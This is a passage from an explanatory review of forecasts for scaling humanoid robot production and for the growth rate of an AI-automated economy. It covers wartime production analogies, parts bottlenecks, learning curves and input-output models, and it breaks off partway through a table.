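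Most buyers also want humanoids for purposes other than labour. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, and another 19% to service and guidance. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in single or double digits per plant. Demand for entertainment robots could level off long before humanoids are good enough to sell as workers.

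Forecasts that assume no sudden leap in robots' skill are modest. IDC expects shipments of about 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and in the Reuters report, Bank of America expects 1.2 million. IFR does not expect mass adoption of humanoids as general helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

### What past demand shocks did to production

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual jobs and nearly every employer wanted them. They look at cases where a war abruptly raised demand for a complicated product, and compare how fast annual production grew before and after. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means production doubled each year, and the last column divides the second factor by the first.

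| Product | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| World production of first-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

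Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a demand shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range leaves out the highest and lowest rows. They drop synthetic rubber with good reason, because an industry that starts from almost nothing can multiply its output very quickly. But the United States still took four years to build that industry, even with wartime urgency and a great deal of government money.

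The case for excluding drones is weaker, since drones are small electric machines with motors and sensors and are in some ways more like robots than tanks are. Production of these drones began in small workshops without purpose-built factories and passed 2 million a year. Yet the growth factor for world production rose by only a fifth. With drones included, the range would start at 1.2.

Production of wheeled robots now grows by a factor of 1.22 a year. Multiplied by the range, this would become 1.7 to 2.7 after a shock, a doubling time of 8 to 16 months. Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months for mature products in general, but their own figures produce a somewhat wider range, because arms would take about 20 months to double at the low end. They give 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds.

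Denain and Rivière expect the doubling time for humanoid production to lengthen from six months to about nine by the end of 2027, and they apply the range to this slower trend. They expect production to be about 200,000 a year by then. That still looks reasonable, because production in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months would bring it to about 230,000 by the end of 2027. A nine-month doubling time means production grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5 to 5.5. Three years of growth at those rates would take production from 200,000 to between 9 and 34 million a year, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

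It is hard to know whether wartime production is too optimistic a comparison for robots. Governments redirected entire industries and had car factories make military vehicles, a power no robot company has. Demand and production collapsed when the wars ended, and a private supplier that fears a similar collapse may hesitate to build a factory for a robot boom. But robots that could do most manual jobs would be worth far more than tanks, so investors might offer more money than any wartime treasury did.

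Price matters more in a market than in a war, because a building firm will buy robots only if they cost less than its crew. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid robot now costs about $100,000 and that perhaps 10,000 are made a year. Todd suggests that costs fall by about 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. Ten doublings would raise production to 10 million a year and cut the cost to about $11,000. But estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40% per doubling. At 5% the robot would still cost $60,000, and at 40% it would cost an implausible $600. If the price stayed near $60,000, many employers in poorer countries would keep their workers, and the demand shock would be smaller than Denain and Rivière assume.

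### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière also work through what a manufacturer would need, starting with a factory, because the historical cases don't show which limits are specific to robots. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. They think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if cost didn't matter, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, though companies there could convert existing car plants. Ford switched a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Humanoid production therefore could not rise much above its trend for most of the first year, however much buyers offered to pay.

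Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space needed to make 10 million humanoids a year using figures for RoboFab, where Agility Robotics makes its Digit humanoid. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet, and Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. Denain and Rivière assume it will make 60% of that, which is roughly as many robots per square foot as car plants make cars. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

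RoboFab is still far from that density, since it makes at most 500 robots a year. At its present output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids would take about 250 Tesla-sized plants instead of 20. Its planned staff of 500 would scale up to nearly 800,000, although larger factories should need fewer workers per robot. Even 800,000 people would be a tiny share of the world's workforce, so a shortage of factory workers is unlikely to hold production back.

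Parts are a tighter limit. The most serious shortage is of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's reference design, six are planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry weight, such as hips. The world makes about 3 million of these a year:

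3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four in each robot. This is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Other parts would run out later:

| Component | Humanoids a year that today's world supply could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (for wrists and fingers) | 1 million |
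| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These ceilings assume that robot makers get the entire world supply. But other customers, including makers of factory arms, would keep buying, so the real ceilings are lower. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robot production would hardly strain the supply.

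More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. The reference design is a cheap or mid-range robot with simple hands, but Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand. If the industry adopted similar hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, and existing suppliers may not be equipped to make enough of the tiny ones that fingers need. Denain and Rivière reply that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and that better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers. This is a fair answer for the first few million robots, but it is less convincing for full automation, which includes all the fiddly repair and care work that robots are worst at.

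Manufacturers can also expand the supply of reducers. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require clean rooms as making chips does, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

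### From the first millions to a billion

Allowing for factories and parts together brings the estimate for humanoids below the one from the wartime comparison. If the shock came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of production at full speed. Denain and Rivière give these annual rates for the end of 2030:

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or near the limit |
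|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Suppose, then, that companies make 10 million humanoids in 2031, that production doubles every year and that no robot wears out. By the end of the nth year they will have made

10 million × (2^n − 1)

The total reaches 30 million by the end of 2032, 150 million by the end of 2034, 630 million by the end of 2036 and 1.27 billion by the end of 2037. If production instead doubles every 16 months, the slow end of Denain and Rivière's range for mature products, the total reaches 924 million by the end of 2038 and passes a billion early in 2039.

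The next table also shows a slower start, with 2 million humanoids made in 2031, and two other doubling times. One is ten months, the current doubling time for quadrupeds, and the other is three years, which is close to the doubling time for drones.

| Doubling time of annual production | Billionth humanoid, 10 million made in 2031 | Billionth humanoid, 2 million made in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2036 | 2038 |
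| 12 months | 2037 | 2039 |
| 16 months | 2039 | 2042 |
| 3 years | 2045 | 2052 |

If robot production doubles every year, starting from a fifth of the expected level adds only about two years to the timeline. Slowing to the growth rate of an established product adds eight years or more, so how long companies can keep up the pace matters more for forecasts than how many robots they can make in 2031.

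Wear makes little difference while production is growing this fast, because most of the robots are new. If each robot lasted five years, only the 30 million made in 2031 and 2032 would have worn out by the end of 2037. Wear matters much more once growth stops, because maintaining a fleet of a billion such robots would take 200 million new ones a year.

Full automation might need more or fewer than a billion robots. Replacing the 1.4 billion manual workers in the earlier illustration would take 560 million robots working 20 hours a day at human speed, which the yearly-doubling example reaches in 2036. At a third of human speed it would take 1.7 billion, which the example reaches in 2038.

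The later years of the example are much more speculative than the start. In 2037 companies would make 640 million humanoids. That would take almost 1,300 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and nearly 1,300 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. Annual production would have doubled about every nine months for 12 years. The wartime expansions lasted only a few years and began in countries that already had large industries to convert, so they offer little support for growth that lasts this long. By the mid-2030s robot makers would have no idle car plants left to take over, and their growth would depend on how fast supplies of steel, motors, machine tools and electricity could expand.

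The starting date may also be too early. For a demand shock to come at the end of 2027, robots would have to master most manual jobs within about a year from now, and they are still far from that. But if the shock came later, the billionth robot would be delayed by less time than the shock, because ordinary demand would keep adding factories in the meantime. If the shock came three years later and IDC's forecast of 510,000 humanoids in 2030 was right, the expansion would start from about 2.5 times the production that Denain and Rivière assume. If production then doubled every year, this higher starting point would make up for more than one of the three years.

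On the other hand, Denain and Rivière leave out advanced AI that could manage the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that help build more robots. Both could speed up production. They expect robot labour to do so only after the first few waves, so including it would change their 2030 figures less than the date of the billionth robot. In the example, 150 million humanoids would exist by the end of 2034, and many of them could be building factories or making reducers. AI managers could help sooner, for instance by designing robots with fewer scarce parts while the first factories were still being built.

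## Estimates of growth when AI directs workers and robots build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate how much AI managers and robots that build robots could speed up physical production. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation, and call it a "rough research note". The explosion in the title is a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

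Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to go through three stages. AI first directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the number of robots doubles in about a year, with later doublings taking less time. Eventually, tiny machines copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar give no calendar dates for these stages, so their work bears on how long full automation would take after AGI arrives, but not on when AGI will arrive.

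### Why physical growth would start later

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over cognitive tasks first, partly because data on physical work is scarce. Physical work is also more varied than AI research, and more can go wrong with it.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical growth to be slower at first, because companies can copy an AI system immediately but would need years to build their first million robots, even with a perfect design. Robots are also improving more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the cost-effectiveness of robots doubles every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for AI algorithms. A commenter on the online version of *The industrial explosion* pointed out that the cited chip data look more like a doubling every four to five years, and one of the two writers agreed. By their estimates, algorithms alone are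 still improving faster than most of the range for robots.

Another reader noted that millions of existing cars and drones could start working as soon as AI could control them well enough. This is a good point about driving, but the world has far too few robots with hands for it to apply to plumbing or bricklaying.

### AI-directed human labour

Once AI can do desk work, a building firm could give each worker a phone with a camera and microphone. AI could watch the work, correct a new plasterer's technique and time deliveries to when the crew needs them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for additional manual workers. This gives 12, which they round to 10.

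The factor for workers comes from differences in pay and output. US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. In one study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of output was about 20% of the average. A worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best of 740, would produce 1.6 times the average. In a similar study, the figure is 1.9.

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) reports standard deviations in worker output of 19% in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex ones. A worker three standard deviations above average would therefore produce 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 times the average output, respectively. So a factor of 2 is about right if AI can make the average worker as good as the best of 740 workers today. If AI only brought the average worker up to the level that one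 in six now exceeds, output would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

These calculations assume that workers' output follows a bell curve. One commenter relayed David Manheim's objection that a few workers may be many times better than the rest, in which case AI could raise output much further. That seems more likely for inventors than for bricklayers, whose pace depends on their bodies and the machines around them.

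For organisations, Davidson and Hadshar use studies in which a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They go no higher than two standard deviations because AI without robots can't quickly improve a firm's equipment. Syverson, one of their sources, found that a US plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. If proportional differences in productivity follow a bell curve, a plant two standard deviations above the typical one would make about 1.7 times as much, which is the bottom of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

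Better management might close only part of that gap. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 US manufacturing plants in *What Drives Differences in Management?* and found that management practices account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. On a log scale, a fifth of a threefold gap is a gain of only 25%. Research spending accounts for about another fifth and information technology for a tenth, and AI could help with both. But a firm may also lead its industry because it owns a patent or has hired the best staff, advantages that an entire economy can't copy. Including good staff here would also partly double-count the gain from more productive workers.

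Davidson and Hadshar give no source for the doubling in the number of manual workers. If handling things takes up 36% of US working hours, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate, doubling that share would mean moving more than half of all other working hours to manual jobs. A commenter doubted that this could happen quickly worldwide, arguing that manual workers already far outnumber office workers and that many office workers would rather live on benefits than switch to manual work.

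The table compares their estimate with a more cautious one.

| Factor | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious estimate | Assumption behind the cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.3 | The average worker rises one standard deviation in a moderately complex job |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.7 | The typical plant rises two standard deviations |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.3 | 60% of workers already do manual work, and half the rest join them |
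| Total | 12 | 2.9 | |

A tenfold gain over five years means growth of 58% a year, and a 2.9-fold gain means 24%. Both figures assume that machines and materials keep up. With GATE's exponents and no new capital, a fourfold increase in effective labour raises output only 2.5-fold, which would reduce the figure of 12 to about 7.

Materials may be the tighter limit. One commenter pointed out that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better-directed workers could not get much more out of them. Mines mostly do too, but the commenter thought better workers could raise output more there. The commenter doubted that the world could make ten times as many of the same goods, but thought a tenfold rise in value was feasible if factories switched to more valuable products such as robots.

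The estimate could also be too low. Another commenter argued that the gap between workers is much wider across countries than within one firm, so AI could help poor countries far more. The authors agreed that their numbers fit the United States best, but added that something other than workers' ability might hold poorer countries back.

Even the cautious estimate matters for growth forecasts, because output would rise before there were many capable robots. The earlier ceilings for an economy with human manual workers and unlimited AI assumed that each worker would produce as much as today. If AI doubled what they produced, the ceilings would double. More productive workers could also build the first robot factories sooner.

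Workers may not want to be managed this way. In Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee agrees that people wearing cameras and earpieces could run a society under AI direction a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably. But he hopes that nobody would put up with it. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that producing the extra output might reduce people's freedom somewhat. A commenter added that instructions can't replace the muscle memory physical skills require, especially if AI keeps changing how the work is done.

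### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, but that robots and factories are no better than today's. They estimate the robot doubling time in two ways.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note has billions, by mistake.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would reproduce itself in 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years. They then adjust this figure:

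- Complex factories often take more than a year to build. They consider this a small problem, because determined companies have built very ambitious ones in less.
- Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and the calculation ignores it. They expect robots to cost less than workers, and think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the rest.
- AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4.

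The last adjustment brings the doubling time to between six months and a year. It relies on the same evidence about firms as the tenfold gain, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. With a factor of 1.7, the doubling time would be 1.2 years.

A bigger omission is the capital outside manufacturing. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries. The $5.4 trillion does not include those industries' mines, power stations and railways, which would also have to double. An estimate can include this capital by using input-output tables.

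The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three shifts and is twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months:

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short an estimate of the time robots would take to double in number. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of its factory, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots are to double in two years, the maker has to recover the cost of each generation's new factories in two years, so that part of the price rises fivefold. Doubling in five months would also require companies to build factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to about two years, which free AI labour in design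 and management might then halve.

They give this method less weight, and rightly. It values the robots' work at today's wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful.

The two methods give a doubling time of about a year or less, although the appendix's final estimate is "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the most recent doubling in the number of factory robots took six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

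The analysis's most important assumption, left implicit until an author explained it in the comments, is that all output is reinvested. The world now reinvests about 20% and consumes the rest. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long, so a doubling time of one year would become five. Owners of robots that paid for themselves in a year would surely reinvest much more than 20%, but people would still need food, housing and medical care.

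Energy is another constraint. A commenter cited studies in which a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it. The one-year figure mentioned earlier is the low end of that range, so a solar-powered economy could double every year only with the best panels. The commenter put the time for a wind turbine at about half a year.

### Faster growth through learning curves

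A constant doubling time rests on the assumption that robots never get cheaper. If the cost of making a robot halved, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon that would happen using learning curves, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They found no reliable learning curve for robots, so they compare several industries.

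| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Energy, agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |

They conclude that robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy measure cumulative research spending instead of units made, so using them assumes that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. The difference matters for chips, whose cost falls by only 20% to 30% when the number produced doubles, according to a commenter.

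Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and three doublings halve the cost. The second doubling then takes 9.5 months, the third 7.6 and the fourth 6. The next table shows how long seven doublings would take, from 10 million robots to 1.28 billion.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | All output reinvested | A fifth of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 7 years | 35 years |
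| 5 | 4.8 years | 24 years |
| 3 | 3.9 years | 19 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years |

How much people reinvest matters more here than how fast robots get cheaper, at least within the range that Davidson and Hadshar consider likely.

The calculation also assumes that everything the robots need gets cheaper along with them. If robots are a quarter of the cost of expansion, and factories, mines and power lines are the rest, halving the price of a robot cuts the total by only an eighth. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any kind of capital with a worse learning curve could hold back the others.

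Learning curves describe how people have learned, and AI might learn differently. One commenter expected superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person, to have a steeper curve because it would need fewer experiments. An author replied that such AI might learn ten times as much from each robot, but only as a one-time gain. The economy would reach a given doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, then continue along the same curve. After further discussion, the author accepted that the AI's curve could be steeper and that curves can flatten. The commenter's example of flattening was firewood, whose price probably stayed about the same for most of human history, however much people gathered.

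Durability is a separate problem. In Asterisk, Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once a product is mass-produced, but says this won't help if a motor in a robot's elbow fails every week. A robot that takes a year to build its replacement and lasts only a year doesn't increase the number of robots.

### Mines and the last human workers

A fully automated economy needs every link in its supply chains, and some are slow to expand. One commenter cited average lead times for mines: more than ten years from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. An author replied that a three-year construction time for mines doesn't prevent the number of robots from doubling every year, because companies could multiply the number of mines by eight every three years. This works for construction if enough known deposits are available, but it doesn't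 remove the exploration delay, though companies could start with known deposits that were previously too expensive to mine.

Some steps in production may still need people. Lee expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person nearby for the rest, such as connecting cables in a crawl space. He roughly guesses that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people to keep it going, because someone has to be at each mine and telephone pole, but he says the number could be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions. Ajeya Cotra thinks general-purpose robots could reduce the number to thousands.

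Needing people for a small share of physical work would not limit growth for some time. If people had to do 1% of all physical work and could get to wherever it was, physical output could rise up to 100-fold, or more than six doublings, before they became the bottleneck. At 5%, it could rise up to 20-fold, or just over four doublings. So Lee could be right that full automation is decades away even if output grows explosively much sooner.

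### Doublings in days or weeks

Davidson and Hadshar expect ordinary robots to reach a limit on how fast they can build things. Smaller machines could build faster, partly because they have more surface area relative to their size and can take in material more quickly. Their last stage is therefore nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and William MacAskill, calls this "atomically precise manufacturing" and discusses the case for the physical economy doubling every week.

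No such technology exists, so the estimate of how fast it could replicate is based on living organisms. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions two can become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly every 29 hours. Rat populations double in about six weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar also check whether growth would first reach a limit on how many robots the Earth can support. With 5% of the sunlight that reaches it, the planet could power 10^14 robots that each use 100 watts, as a human body does. That is a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoids built by 2025. Under Davidson and Hadshar's learning curves, an increase of that size would shorten the doubling time from a year to a few days in the slowest case, a few hours in the middle one and less than a second in the fastest. No machine could copy itself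 in less than a second, so the result mainly shows that extending a learning curve this far is unreliable.

They originally described days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. A commenter objected that there is no reason to think evolution found the fastest possible design, since vehicles can go faster than cheetahs. One author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but added that because a fruit fly can't build a steelworks, the true limit could also be slower.

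Another commenter questioned the comparison, arguing that animals grow quickly because they eat ready-made organic compounds. This takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram, while industry needs about 100 to turn rock into machines. An author replied that duckweed, a plant, makes its own food and can double in a few days. The commenter responded that duckweed is very simple and gets its materials from air and water. Duckweed is therefore better evidence that biological material can grow fast than that metal machines can.

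Opinions on the overall pace vary widely. One commenter found the analysis close to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, but guessed that its pace was two to four times slower. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that scenario, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects a rapid transformation of the physical economy, driven partly by competition between the United States and China. A reader of *The industrial explosion* on another forum called its claims "super unlikely" and offered to bet against them.

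Nanotechnology would have little effect on the date of full automation if it came after ordinary robots, since a billion robots might already be at work by then. It would matter much more if AI could invent it before ordinary robots were widespread. Several commenters expect superintelligent AI to do this, and one author thinks there is some chance of it. Cotra also considers it plausible, while Lee thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

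## Input-output estimates of how fast an automated economy could expand

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of online studies, includes the mines, power stations and railways missing from Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculates that a fully automated economy using current production methods could double every 14 months if it reinvested all its output. But it would first need several years to build up the industries that make machines and metal.

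### How the method works

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. For aluminium smelting, it lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the US government's 2017 table, which covers 398 industries and is the most recent detailed one.

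For each industry, the calculation needs three sets of numbers:

- the goods and services it uses up to make a dollar of output
- the machines and buildings it needs for each dollar of annual output
- the share of those machines and buildings that wears out each year.

If nobody consumes anything, all output either goes into making other goods, replaces worn-out capital or adds new capital. In symbols,

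x = A x + D x + g B x

where x is the list of every industry's output, A holds the inputs used up, D the replacements, B the capital required and g the growth rate. Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the highest g with every industry growing in step. This is the maximum growth rate, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

A small example economy has only steelworks and machine makers. Machines are the only kind of capital, and 10% of them wear out each year. Steelworks need $2 of machines for every $1 of steel they make in a year. Machine makers need $1 of machines and use up $0.50 of steel for every $1 of machines they make in a year.

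Suppose the machine makers produce $100 of machines a year. They have $100 of machines themselves and need $50 of steel, for which the steelworks need another $100 of machines. The economy therefore has $200 of machines, of which $20 wear out each year. The other $80 of new machines add to the stock:

(100 − 0.10 × 200) / 200 = 0.40

The maximum growth rate is 0.40 a year. Leaving out the steelworks and counting only the machine makers' own capital would give 0.90, so it matters to include the whole supply chain.

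New machines start making more machines straight away, so growth compounds within the year. At a rate of g, output doubles in 0.693/g years, or 1.7 years in this example. Binder's rates also compound within the year, so a rate of 0.59 a year means output is 80% higher after a year.

### What slows steady growth

The US data give a maximum growth rate of 0.61 a year if labour is free and plants run for the same hours as now. This is close to the one-year doubling in *The industrial explosion*, though Davidson and Hadshar got that figure by assuming that AI would manage factories much better than people do.

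An automated economy could also run its plants for more hours. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, working day and night but still stopping for maintenance. Binder thinks robots would do at least this well. The table starts with free labour, and each later row adds another factor that slows growth.

| What the estimate includes | Rate at current utilisation | Rate at emergency utilisation | Doubling time at emergency utilisation |
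|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

**Robots and computing.** Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000. If it works around the clock at human speed, and a human worker costs $30 an hour, it does about $263,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks:

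30,000 / (30 × 8,760) = 0.11 years

This is optimistic for robots like today's. A $100,000 robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day would take 16 months to pay for itself.

The growth rate depends more on how much extra capital the economy has to build than on payback. Binder assumes a robot does the work of about four people, so its body costs $7,500 per worker replaced. Computing adds about $3,300, if one server can do the cognitive work of 130 people. Both are small compared with the cost of the factories, vehicles and power lines that workers already use. In the fastest-growing economy modelled, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

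Binder also tries robots and computing that cost ten times as much. At current utilisation, the growth rate then falls from 0.56 to 0.33, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The growth rate falls by two fifths, although Binder writes in his later essay that a tenfold increase in cost would not affect growth significantly. An increase of that size is plausible, because the slow $100,000 robot described above would do the work of only 1.2 people. It would therefore cost about $82,000 per worker replaced, or 11 times what Binder assumes.

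The cost of computing is even less certain, because the estimate he uses for the brain's computing rate has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Replying to readers as djbinder, he accepts that growth could be much slower if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, but he expects costs to fall quickly.

As miners use up the best deposits, they need more machinery for each tonne of metal. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. In an economy five times as large, miners would have to use ore with about 0.25%, and Binder estimates that each tonne of copper would take twice as much capital. Iron is so plentiful that its cost would hardly change. Across all metals, declining ore quality lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02.

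Oil is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock took about 500 billion barrels, a third of all the oil ever extracted, and that about 1,500 billion barrels remain. An economy five times the size of today's would need at least 2,500 billion barrels. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

Growth would be considerably slower if electricity came from nuclear or solar power. At emergency utilisation and projected 2030 costs, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The table's allowance for mining and energy lowers it only to 0.70. Starting from 0.45 or 0.50 instead and applying similar lags gives a final rate before consumption of about 0.40 to 0.44, which means doubling every 1.6 to 1.7 years. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial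 Explosion* that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. Even 0.40 may therefore be too high for an economy that runs mainly on solar power.

**Construction lags.** A half-built factory ties up steel and concrete without producing anything. This matters more when growth is fast, because the same materials could have gone into something that was already reproducing itself. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with a single industry:

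g × e^(g × lag) = r

where r is the growth rate without a lag and g is the rate with one. If r is 0.80, a three-month lag lowers growth to 0.68, a one-year lag to 0.49 and a two-year lag to 0.38.

Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings and other structures. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month lag corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, so this lag is reasonable for a simple factory but short for a mine or a nuclear power station. Raising the lags to two years for structures and six months for equipment only lowers Binder's rate from 0.79 to 0.46.

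**Consumption.** To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society would choose to save:

growth = (M − ρ) / η

M is the maximum growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. A ρ of 10% and an η of 1.5 reproduce his results to within rounding. These values lower the growth rate from a maximum of 0.59 to about 0.32, which means people reinvest a little over half of what the economy could put into growth.

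Binder thinks competition could push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries can each grow at 0.80 but one of them reinvests only half, the other will produce about twice as much after two years. This gives countries an incentive to reinvest more, especially if they fear each other's armies. But a government that cut consumption to compete would also have to stay in power.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

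An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if its industries are the right size relative to one another. In the example above, suppose that the total stock of machines is the same, but the steelworks have $160 worth and the machine makers only $40. The machine makers then produce $40 worth of new machines a year, half of which replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows at 10% a year instead of 40%.

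The best response is to send every new machine to the machine makers. Their capacity then doubles in nine months, and after 1.4 years the two industries are in balance. By then the steelworks have lost a little capacity because nobody has replaced their worn-out machines. The steelworks take about 3.5 years in all to double their original capacity, but the next doubling takes only 1.7 years.

The US economy similarly makes plenty of consumer goods and services but far too little machinery and metal for rapid growth.

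| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Binder models the change with a simpler table of 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry should produce and invest, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which supply electricity, take the longest of the key industries.

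Energy supply is slow to expand because it is already large and because power stations and grids need a lot of capital for each dollar of electricity they sell. Machinery, by contrast, is such a small industry that diverting a little of the economy's output can double it. Since every other industry uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the size of the economy.

The next table gives his results at emergency utilisation. The savings rate is the largest share of GDP that the economy can invest.

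| Savings rate | Average lag | First doubling of energy supply | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 more years |
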